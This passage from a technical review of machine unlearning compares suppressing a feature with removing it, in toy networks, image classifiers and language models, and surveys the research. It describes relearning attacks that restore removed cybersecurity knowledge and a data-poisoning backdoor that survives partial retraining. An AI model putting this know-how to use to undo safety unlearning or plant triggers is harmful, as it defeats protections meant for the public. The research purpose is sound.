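| A alone, magnitude 1 | -1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Neither | -1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The suppressed scores still rank B highest, but the ReLU turns them all into 0. The old bias lifts B's score back above zero.

The last column is a control. Taking the absolute value also produces an output when B is present, but a larger one when only A is present. In the real networks, this repair had an AUROC of 0.159 on mixed inputs, far worse than guessing, and it ranked A alone above B alone in all 100 networks. But on inputs that contained B, its average squared error was 0.229, almost the same as the 0.223 for the restored bias. Testing only inputs with B would therefore have made the two repairs look about equally good.

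Restoring the old bias recovers some of the network's ability to detect B, but not all of it. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Changing the bias moves all scores up or down together, so it can't fix the order of inputs that are ranked wrongly. Some of the confusion existed before suppression. Because A and B cancel, A at 0.3 without B gives the same hidden state as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, and no decoder can tell them apart. The repair is a way of studying the network. An outsider couldn't use it as an attack without an earlier copy, because it requires the old bias.

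The training objective didn't require the network to lose its ability to detect B. With the penalty Samanta and colleagues used, the best solution divides B's output by 17, which preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC. Training instead drove the output to zero on nearly all inputs. An output that is zero everywhere has no gradient, which may be why training didn't find the better solution.

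When GELU, a smooth function that lets some negative values through, replaced the ReLU at the output, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but the AUROC only from 0.853 to 0.851. An output can therefore be close to zero and still distinguish the two kinds of input almost as well as before.

### The cost of removing a shared direction

An editor could try to remove B from the hidden state itself, most simply by deleting the hidden state's component along B's direction. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions of A and B, this leaves A with √(1 - ρ²) of its length. For an antipodal pair, ρ is -1, so A disappears along with B. In 30 such networks, the deletion lowered B's AUROC to 0.499 but raised the average squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B at the output left A's error unchanged.

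When A and B are not exactly opposite, a linear map P can delete B and keep A intact, but only by stretching other directions. Let v be a vector of length 1 along B, and s a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, chosen so that A's direction is

u = ρv + √(1 - ρ²) · s.

If P sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, then √(1 - ρ²) · Ps must equal u, so P stretches s by a factor of (1 - ρ²)^(-1/2). Samanta and colleagues prove that no such map has a smaller maximum stretch.

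| Cosine ρ between A and B | Minimum stretch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| -0.5 | 1.15 |
| -0.9 | 2.29 |
| -0.99 | 7.09 |
| -1 | Impossible |

In a crowded hidden space, the stretched direction usually contains parts of other features, and the map amplifies those too. Accepting some error helps only a little. Suppose ρ is -0.99, each feature's direction has length 1, and the map can't stretch any direction by more than a factor of 2. Then the error in A plus the remainder of B is still at least about 0.72.

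*LEACE* (2023), a well-known method for linear removal, is designed instead to make the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting a chosen label. In one example, the two coordinates are X1 and X2 = X1 + Z, where X1 and the unwanted label Z are independent and each is +1 or -1. Setting X2 to zero erases Z, with an average squared change of 2. Replacing X2 with X1 also erases Z, but the change is only 1, because the part of X2 that comes from X1 survives. The method is not guaranteed to preserve every other feature. When Samanta and colleagues applied it to the antipodal networks, it erased B (AUROC 0.502) and damaged A about as much as the simple deletion did.

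*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the edit preserve the correlation between the hidden state and another label. Its method, SPLICE, finds the smallest change that meets both requirements. SPLICE works only if the two labels correlate with different directions in the hidden space, so it can't separate an exactly antipodal pair either. It can also distort the hidden state and sometimes fails in the middle layers of a language model.

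They also prove that if a linear classifier is refitted after the edit, with no penalty on the size of its weights, all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. The extra care taken over A helps mainly when the rest of the network stays fixed.

### When the encoder can change

Samanta and colleagues point out that freezing the encoder guarantees that B's direction survives suppression, so the bias result doesn't show whether training would have preserved B if the encoder could change. They therefore repeated the suppression with the encoder learning at the same rate as the decoder. The length of B's encoder vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the frozen encoder. A linear probe trained to detect B from the hidden state scored 0.511, down from 0.867. Even when the encoder learnt at a tenth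 of the decoder's rate, the probe scored only 0.528.

Even with a frozen encoder, restoring the old bias does not always repair the network. In networks with an additional trainable layer between the encoder and the output, it raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688, still below the original 0.787, because the middle layer had changed too.

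B hadn't vanished completely from the networks with trainable encoders. A more flexible probe made of decision trees still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. The trees may detect what a linear probe misses because about 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features. On these inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a tree can separate the two cases however small the difference is. Detecting B on those inputs alone, and guessing on the rest, would give an AUROC of about 0.68. This figure is calculated from the way the inputs were generated and isn't a result from the study, but it fits another of the study's findings. When Samanta and colleagues added random noise a tenth as large as the typical hidden state, the trees' AUROC fell to 0.502.

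The penalty on B's output was not needed to weaken B. Samanta and colleagues took the networks in which they had suppressed B with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and continued training in three different ways:

| Further training | Length of B's encoder vector | Linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
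| Only the other 15 outputs, with B always set to 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's output, with the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B, whereas training B's own output to be small hardly weakened it.

The reason is interference. Whenever B is present, it shifts the hidden state from which the other outputs are computed. B occurs independently of the other features, so the shift carries no information about them and only adds error. Normal training preserves B's encoder vector despite this error because B's own output depends on it. Once the loss no longer depends on that output, shrinking the vector only reduces error.

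Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this argument. Let v be B's contribution to the hidden state, σ² the variance of B's magnitude and n the number of outputs. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv,

where the matrix H measures how strongly those outputs respond to each direction in the hidden space. Gradient descent with very small steps then shrinks v exponentially in every direction that affects the other outputs, and leaves it alone in directions that don't.

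The theorem assumes that B is independent of the other features and doesn't change which ReLUs are active. Independence is a strong assumption for real data. If B tends to occur with a feature that the network has to output, B's signal helps predict that feature, so training may preserve part of the signal. For example, knowledge about a dangerous virus tends to appear alongside a lot of ordinary biology.

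### What decides between suppression and removal?

Training on everything except the target restored the clause in many of the DNF networks but nearly eliminated B in the autoencoders. The number of outputs could explain the difference. A DNF network has a single output for all its clauses, and the clauses share neurons, so training that strengthens the other clauses can also strengthen parts of the network that the target clause uses. In the autoencoder, every feature has its own output. Training the other outputs doesn't change B's output weights or bias, and B can only interfere with those other outputs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

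Training the other outputs weakened B only if B occurred in the training inputs. When B was set to zero, its encoder vector kept its full length. A retain set leaves out the forget set, so training on it may do little to weaken the code for an unwanted feature. If the same holds in larger networks, removing a feature might require training on inputs that contain it, with a loss that penalises its effect on other answers.

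Together the studies show that a network can fail every test of a feature while its code for that feature stays almost intact. An edit that can't change the weights that compute the feature can only suppress it. Even when an edit can change them, it may not remove the feature, since gradient ascent could have changed the code in the DNF networks but barely did.

Image classifiers provide further evidence that access to the right weights is not enough to remove a feature. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forget one of ten image classes by giving random wrong labels to images of that class. They compared three versions of the edit, which could change the half of the weights that seemed most relevant to the class, a random half, or all of them. Each time, the network stopped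 naming the class altogether. They then averaged the network's internal representations of five images from the class and checked whether other images of the class lay closest to that average. Between 93% and 94% did in all three versions, compared with 41.5% in a network trained from scratch without the class.

About 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class fell in the later layers, so all three versions changed mostly the same part of the network. Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block of layers and the classifier, which forced the edit into the earlier layers. The network again stopped predicting the class, but a linear probe could still detect it. The training objective required only wrong labels, which the network could produce without losing the class internally. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the test with averaged representations couldn't distinguish the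 edited networks from retrained ones.

Resetting layers may remove more than other unlearning methods do. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on an image model by copying features of the forgotten class from the original model into a middle layer of the edited one. With most methods, the model then recognised the class again. EU-K, which resets some of the layers, was the only method with 0% recovery in every layer they tested, on both datasets. But the test supplies the features and amplifies them tenfold, so it shows whether the later layers can still use them, not whether the edited model still computes them. This may also be why the test restored up to 99.6% accuracy in a model that had been retrained without the class. That model started from a pretrained checkpoint, so it could have inherited layers that respond to the class even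 though the retraining data excluded it.

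## How close does unlearning come to retraining without the data?

A network that never saw a class may still learn many of its features from other classes. A probe that detects a forgotten class therefore shows that unlearning failed only if it would detect less in such a network. For this reason, researchers compare an unlearned network with one retrained on the retain set alone. Most fast methods fall well short of this standard, and for some safety purposes retraining is the wrong standard.

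### Retraining as the standard

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls an unlearning method exact if it returns the model that retraining without the deleted data would return. When training involves random choices, each possible model must be as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining. A certified method provably comes close to this, while a heuristic method has no guarantee. Most methods for deep networks are heuristic.

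Exact unlearning is easy for some simple models. To remove a number from an average, we can subtract it from the stored total and divide by the new count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did much the same with an image classifier whose features they designed by hand, before seeing any data. Its only trained part is a linear layer, whose best weights depend on the data through two sums. They subtracted the deleted images' contributions from these sums and rechecked the few later choices that could change. In all 2,400 deletion requests, this gave the same model as retraining, up to rounding error. But the hand-designed classifier was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data that trained those features.

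In a network trained by gradient descent, the features depend on the data, and each update depends on all the earlier ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves one consequence for a form of linear regression. If two models train on the same data in different orders and then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent, the small difference between them grows exponentially with the number of ascent steps. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model.

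Testing a model's answers can't settle whether data are gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this by adding the original network's hidden features to an unlearned model and connecting them to the output with weights of zero. The model's answers stay the same on every input, but a probe can recover everything it could recover from the original. They therefore recommend retraining several models from different random seeds and running the same probe on every layer of each. If the unlearned model scores above the range of the retrained models, this suggests that the method left information hidden in the model, while a score below the range means that it erased more than retraining would.

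Retraining is also a limited goal, because it removes only the influence of the examples identified for removal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used poisoned training images to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a trigger made it give a wrong answer. When they knew only 10% of the poisoned images and retrained without those, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time. Editing a single layer cut the success rate to 1.5–7.8%, but earlier layers still stored the trigger, and the attack returned after one to ten training steps.

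Related data cause a similar problem. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), the forget set is one kind of image from a broader group, such as aquarium fish among fish. Models retrained without these images often still classify them fairly well. That is acceptable if the aim is privacy, since the retrained model learned nothing from the deleted images. If the aim is to remove a dangerous skill, matching retraining perfectly is not enough when the retrained model learns the skill from related data.

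### A deletion that calls for a new feature

Retraining without the data can add a feature that the original model never had, as well as remove some, so unlearning cannot always match it by removing features alone. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs such a case.

Each example in their construction has a label y of +1 or -1 and an input with two parts. The first part, the shortcut, is a single number equal to c times y, so it always determines the label. The second is a pair of numbers proportional to two random bits, z1 and z2. The label equals the XOR z1z2 in the retained group and -z1z2 in the forgotten group, which makes up a fraction ε of the data.

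The two groups also differ in scale. The pair is √ε times the bits in the retained group and √(1-ε) times the bits in the forgotten one. For ε = 0.05, the correlation between the label and the product of the pair works out as follows:

| Group | Share of the data | Label times product of the pair | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 95% | +0.05 | +0.0475 |
| Forgotten | 5% | -0.95 | -0.0475 |

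The contributions cancel, so the XOR is invisible to a learner that relies on averages over the full data.

The network is small enough to solve exactly. With s for the shortcut and z̃ for the scaled pair, its output is

f = a·s + ½(u·z̃)² - ½(v·z̃)²,

where a is a single weight and u and v are pairs of weights. The two squares can represent an XOR, because if u = (p, q) and v = (p, -q), their difference gives 2pq times the product of the pair. Training starts with a = 0 and with u and v both equal to (δ, 0), so the squares cancel. On the full data, the two groups push u and v in opposite directions with equal force, and neither ever moves. Only a grows, and the network relies entirely on the shortcut. Once the forgotten group is gone, nothing balances the push from the retained group, and the XOR feature starts to grow.

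Dolgova and colleagues define features by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden activations vary most. A feature's strength is the variance along its direction. In the original network, the XOR feature has exactly zero strength throughout training. In the retrained network, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the XOR's tends to zero as training time goes to infinity.

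The construction needs an exact balance and equal starting weights. A small group can cancel a large one only because its two numbers are larger, by a factor of 4.4 when ε is 0.05 and about 10 when ε is 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that a small deletion can change which features a network learns, but not how often this happens with real data.

The limit is also very far away. Once the shortcut fits the data well, the gradients shrink exponentially and training slows down. We can calculate the ratio at finite times from the formulas in the proof. For ε = 0.05 and c = δ = 1, it falls like this:

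| Training time (steps times step size) | Shortcut strength divided by XOR strength |
|---|---|
| 100 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 580 |
| 10^30 | about 1 |

Smaller starting weights make the wait longer. So in this example a retrained network would learn the new feature, but in any realistic training run it would still rely mainly on the shortcut.

### Random labels and gradient ascent

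The random-label method takes the fully trained network and trains it on the forgotten examples with labels chosen by coin flip. The best response to random labels is an output of zero, which favours neither answer. The network could get there by losing the shortcut. But on the forgotten examples the XOR points to the opposite label, so the network can also reach zero by learning the XOR and letting it cancel the shortcut. Training does some of each and stops when

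a·c = 2(1-ε)·pq,

where the left side is the shortcut's contribution on a forgotten example and the right side is the XOR's. This resembles the added negative evidence in the four-neuron example, which silenced a clause without removing its code.

Dolgova and colleagues prove that the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength then tends to (1-ε)/(2ε), which is 9.5 for ε = 0.05 and 49.5 for ε = 0.01. Training on the retain set at the same time leaves this limit unchanged. The retrained network's ratio tends to zero, so the random-label method converges to a different solution, one that gives the shortcut too much weight. At realistic training times, however, the retrained network's ratio can be far above the random-label limit. It is still about 900 after 1,000 units of time in the table above, so random labels taken to their limit would give the XOR too much weight compared with that network.

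Gradient ascent on the forgotten examples passes through the right ratio, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. If the original network trained for a time T, the time gradient ascent needs approaches a fixed fraction of T as T grows. This fraction gets closer to 1 as the starting weights shrink or the shortcut gets stronger. With ε = 0.05 and c = 1, the formula in the proof gives a fraction of about 0.3 for δ = 1 and about 0.9 for δ = 0.1.

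The delay comes from small gradients, as on the plateau in parity learning, but here they are small because the network already fits the examples to be forgotten almost perfectly. Gradient ascent starts with the same small gradients that training ended with. The comparison assumes that both procedures use the same step size, so larger steps could make gradient ascent much faster.

### When one step is enough

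Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single large step can succeed. They start from a network that is close to a KKT point, the kind of solution that gradient flow approaches when it fits all its training data. At a KKT point, the weights are a sum with one term for each training example:

θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇N(xᵢ).

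Here ∇N(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on example i, and λᵢ is a nonnegative coefficient. A step of gradient ascent on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's gradient. With the right step size, the multiple is exactly λᵢ, and the example's term disappears. The loss gradient on a well-fitted example is tiny, so the step size must be correspondingly large. Choosing it this way avoids the slow start that Dolgova and colleagues describe.

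Removing a term is harmless only if the other examples didn't depend on it. A linear model with two weights shows why. Suppose three examples all have the label +1, and their inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, -0.6). The smallest weights that give each example an output of at least 1 are (2, 1), which equal

2.5 · (0, 1) + 2.5 · (0.8, -0.6).

The example (1, 0) has no term because its output is already 2 with the weights needed for the third example. If we subtract the third example's term, the weights become (0, 2.5) and the output on (1, 0) falls to zero. Retraining without the third example gives weights of (1, 1), which classify both remaining examples correctly.

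The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the training inputs to be almost at right angles. For m examples and n hidden neurons, the inner product of any two inputs may be at most 0.01/(4mn), while each input has a length close to 1. With 10 examples and 100 neurons, the limit is 0.0000025. Random inputs of length 1 in d dimensions have inner products of around 1/√d, so they would need about 160 billion dimensions to meet this limit. Melamed and colleagues illustrate the effect of the step size with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, which is far outside the theorem's conditions. Even there, a step size far from the predicted one gave a worse result.

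The success criterion is weaker than matching a retrained network. It requires the edited weights to point in nearly the same direction as some approximate KKT point for the retained data. Retraining also leads to such a point, so an edited network must meet this criterion to match a retrained one. But a nonlinear network can have several KKT points for the same data, and the edited network may be near a different one than retraining would reach. For linear models the solution is unique, and the unlearning step recovers almost the same direction as retraining.

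The theorem is therefore suited to removing individual examples that a network has memorised, and it extends to small sets of examples with a suitable coefficient for each. A DNF clause is harder to remove, because many overlapping examples support it and share inputs with examples of other clauses. Kodama and colleagues used gradient ascent on such networks and found that it suppressed the clause but left the clause's code almost unchanged.

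### What image classifiers keep and lose

Even networks with identical outputs may diverge after further training. In the toy example of unlearning "x3 AND x4", the two edited networks gave the same answers, but only the one that had kept the clause's neuron could begin to relearn the clause from a gradient step on the output weights.

Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let φ(x) be a network's hidden activations on input x. A step on example i changes the output on example j in proportion to the inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). So two networks with the same outputs respond identically to every such step only if these inner products match for every pair of examples.

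They then tested eight unlearning methods on small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes form 20 groups. They removed one class from each group, which was 20% of the training data, and compared 20 networks per method with retrained ones. Seven of the methods brought accuracy on the removed classes below 3%, close to the retrained networks' 0%, but influence unlearning left it at 100%.

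To see what the networks had kept, the researchers trained a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower and froze all the other layers. They also scored how many of the retrained networks' features were missing on these images, where 0 means that every feature has a close match.

| Network | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original, nothing removed | 0.049 | 89.7% |
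| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

The random-label networks scored about 15 percentage points lower than the retrained ones. But the original network did almost as well as the retrained one, so it already had most of the features that help with flowers. The loss therefore looks more like damage to existing features than a failure to learn new ones. Both the original and the retrained networks started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of images, rather than from random weights, and could have inherited the useful features from that model.

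The direct comparison between original and retrained networks is better evidence for the theorem. The retrained networks lacked some of the original's features and had gained a similar amount that the original lacked. Dolgova and colleagues also tested networks edited with SalUn, a method that changes only selected weights. Adding features that the retrained networks had but the edited ones lacked restored most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not, so the missing features probably caused the loss.

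In another test, each network, including the retrained one, got a new final layer trained on the retain set plus half of the forgotten images. The further a network's features were from the retrained network's, the more the two networks' accuracies on the forgotten classes differed. Ordinary accuracy scores predicted this difference poorly. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on those scores, but its features on the forgotten images were the furthest away. When the new final layer was trained only on the retain set, every method, even influence unlearning, scored 0% on the forgotten classes. That result is uninformative because the new layer had no examples of those classes to learn from.

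The clearest comparison of relearning in unlearned and retrained networks also comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made networks trained on CIFAR-10 unlearn 500 unusual images of aeroplanes. Networks retrained without these images classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level. They then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% in many of the unlearned networks but stayed near 50% in the retrained ones.

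The unlearned networks can't have learnt the answers from the retained images, or the retrained ones would have improved too. Some influence of the deleted images must have survived. Similarly, in many of the DNF networks, training on the other clauses brought back a suppressed clause. The test had to use unusual images because retrained networks already answer almost perfectly on typical ones, which makes them impossible to distinguish from networks that have kept something.

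Methods that left the weights close to their original values were the easiest to reverse. One of the most resistant methods added random noise to every weight and then fine-tuned on the retain set, though the resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance can be a misleading measure of robustness in language models, because a random or destructive change also moves the weights a long way. It argues that a robust edit has to mainly change the weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for everything else.

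### Why relearning can be fast

The theory of parities suggests a reason for fast relearning. Suppose a network has learnt a parity on k of its n input bits. Finding those k bits by gradient descent takes about n^(k-1) steps. If an edit suppresses the parity but leaves the neurons that respond to those bits, relearning doesn't have to find the bits again. It only has to fit a new function of them, which has at most 2^k Fourier coefficients. For n = 1,000 and k = 4, finding the bits takes about 10^9 steps, while the new function has at most 16 coefficients.

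This is an inference from the theorems, none of which covers an edited network. One figure counts steps and the other counts unknowns, so their ratio is not a predicted speed-up. The advantage exists only if the surviving neurons represent the relevant bits in a form that the output layer can use. A four-bit parity, for example, needs neurons that respond differently to different numbers of true bits. The bound of 2^k also becomes large for long parities, reaching about a million for k = 20.

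Suppressed clauses returned faster in the DNF networks, which fits the argument but is a weak test of it, because the variables of a clause are easy to find from scratch. The advantage should be much larger for a four-bit parity among many inputs. One could test this by suppressing the parity in a trained network and comparing how long it takes to return with how long a new network takes to learn it.

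Fast relearning shows that something of the forget set has survived only if the unlearned network relearns faster than one retrained without that data. Suppose a network has separate outputs for the parities x1x2x3, x4 and x1x2x3x4, and the developer wants to remove only the third. A network retrained on the other two would still have to find all four bits, so it could also learn the missing parity quickly.

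The computation needed to learn features also limits unlearning when a deletion requires a new feature. Dolgova and colleagues used an XOR of the only two bits available, which is easy to find. If the new feature were a four-bit parity among 1,000 inputs, retraining would need about 10^9 steps to find it. An unlearning method that starts from the original network would have no advantage in finding it, because that network never singled out those bits. So unlearning can take much less computation than retraining only if the original network already has most of the features that the retrained one would use.

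### Relearning in language models

Nobody can list the relevant bits in a language model, but researchers can measure which parts of its hidden activations change during unlearning and which later change back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for the open model Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They found that a few directions account for most of the variance in its MLP activations on the forget set. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these dominant directions. Later fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions.

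They explain this with a simplified theory that treats the model as linear in its weights. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that is reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

1 - exp(-c·σ²·T),

where c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The theory assumes that the fine-tuning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. It also leaves out the formation of new features, which is the expensive part of learning a parity. It is therefore a theory of how existing features come back into use.

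To avoid simply teaching the answers again, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts they had removed and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. RMU, a method that pushes hidden activations towards a random vector, lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. Fine-tuning on the other facts raised it back to 54.6%.

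If dominant directions cause this fragility, unlearning along minor directions should last longer. On its own, that change barely helped, and accuracy still returned to 53.9%. It helped more when combined with an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 50.5% with that technique alone and 43.3% with both. With a different unlearning method, it was 37.2% and 31.6%, respectively. The split between dominant and minor directions probably explains part of the fragility, but the small effect of using minor directions alone suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

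*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on two language models, with six and seven billion parameters. It classifies forgetting by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it damages other abilities. Only one case seemed to meet the goal of irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact. After repeated unlearning requests, some models lost both the target knowledge and their general abilities, then recovered both with brief fine-tuning, so even a collapse in performance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

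In one test, the forget set contained scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained data, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set raised it back to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than the result for aeroplane images, because the fine-tuning data contained the material the model was supposed to have forgotten. Fine-tuning would also have improved a model that had never seen this material, but measuring by how much would have required retraining a language model, which took too much compute. Fine-tuning on data from the retain set or on unrelated text also restored performance, but more slowly.

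### Models that never learnt the material

Filtering the data before pretraining comes closest to the retraining standard for a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training withstood. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

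This fits the argument that learning features takes a lot of training, since a model that never formed the relevant ones has to find them. The resistance has limits, because the filtered models learnt a good deal of ordinary biology that further training could build on. They could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and changing the training data does not prevent that.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated the effect of a model's outputs from the effect of its starting weights. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen the relevant data. Its behaviour changed as intended, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. A randomly initialised student trained on the outputs of an unlearned model was much more resistant to relearning, as the distilled DNF networks were. Both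 students had suitable outputs to imitate, but the first kept the hidden features of the model it started from.

Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and using the result as the student. More noise made the unlearned skill harder to relearn but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which helps considerably when nobody knows which documents taught the model a skill. The saving in computation is smaller because the noise also damages features the model should keep, and the student has to relearn them.

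## Can one skill or fact be changed without damaging others?

The surest way to keep a skill out of a model is never to teach it, but narrow training can fail because a network may need practice on simpler tasks before it can learn a difficult one. A developer who wants a model that only writes Python, for example, might find that training on Python alone doesn't work, and would then have to train a broad model and remove the unwanted skills. The more of the network those skills share with the others, which researchers call entanglement, the greater the risk that removing them will damage the skills worth keeping.

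### Skills built from simpler skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, study this with compositional multitask sparse parity. The inputs are 0 or 1, and they are either control bits or task bits. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, and no two sets overlap. The network has to report whether the sets whose control bits are on contain an odd number of 1s in total. With three control bits and the task bits 101 100 011, for example, the labels are:

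| Control bits | Selected task bits | Number of 1s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 101 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 100 011 | 5 | 1 |

A single control bit selects a simple skill, and several control bits together select a composite skill. The answer to a composite question is the XOR of the answers from the simple skills it combines.

In the main experiment, the network had to learn four simple skills of four bits each and their composite, a parity on 16 of 64 task bits. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learnt the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learnt it within the same limit.

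The simple skills act like the lower steps of a staircase. Once a network has found their bits, the composite adds no new ones. By the conjectured leap formula, a 16-bit parity among 64 inputs takes about 10^27 steps, and a four-bit parity about 260,000. (This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes uniform inputs and the control bits are not uniform.)

These networks had two hidden layers, so the first could compute the simple parities and the second could combine them. Networks with one hidden layer learnt more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even the shallow networks learnt the composite faster than networks trained on it alone, so the simple skills must help in some other way too, probably by revealing which bits matter.

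Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result shows that broad training is sometimes necessary, but not how often.

### Pruning one skill and keeping another

Other networks in the study learnt two families of skills, each with three simple skills and their nine-bit composite. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one composite and remove the other by pruning. They scored each hidden neuron by how much deleting it changed the loss on the composite they wanted to keep, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons first.

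Accuracy on the wanted composite soon fell with pruning, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it even after heavier pruning. That is too little training to learn the composite from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. Some of the unwanted composite could often be recovered too, even after pruning as far as the wanted skill allowed. In other networks, the same procedure removed it robustly. The outcome varied with the network's width and random seed. Some neurons mattered to most of the skills, including skills from different families, much like neurons with overlapping codes in the DNF networks.

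What made removal reliable was a period of extra training on the wanted composite before pruning, with a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²).

Each group g contains the weights of one neuron, so the penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 have a penalty of 7, while a single neuron of length 5 has a penalty of only 5. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises squares, would give 25 in both cases. The group lasso therefore favours using fewer neurons. It also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are small, so neurons that aren't needed for the wanted skill can reach zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted composite at any level of pruning.

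This suits a developer who wants to keep one skill and lose the rest. But unlearning usually aims to remove one skill, so the extra training would have to cover everything the model should keep.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, to specialise it in Python code. Testing every neuron by deletion would have taken too long, so they estimated the scores from gradients. At first, removing the lowest-scoring parts did less harm than removing random parts, but further training closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed half of the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions. When the model with targeted pruning had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

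Perhaps Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons, but the scores may also have failed to identify them. The scores correlated well with the measured effect of deletion for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for residual stream dimensions (0.05), so that half of the "targeted" pruning was close to random. The experiment also doesn't show whether pruning removed anything unwanted, because Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python. They acknowledge this and add that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

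*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar failure. Resetting every parameter that was important to the forget set removed the information but also destroyed knowledge the model should have kept. The final method resets only parameters that matter mainly to the forget set.

### Training that keeps skills apart

Overlap between skills or facts can be hard to foresee. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that making a language model unlearn one entity can damage its knowledge of unrelated entities with overlapping representations. To test whether overlap causes such damage, researchers need models that differ in how much their representations overlap.

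*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns what. The network computes its output as usual, but as gradients pass back through it during training, a mask blocks them at points that depend on the example. Each kind of example can then update only its own part of the network.

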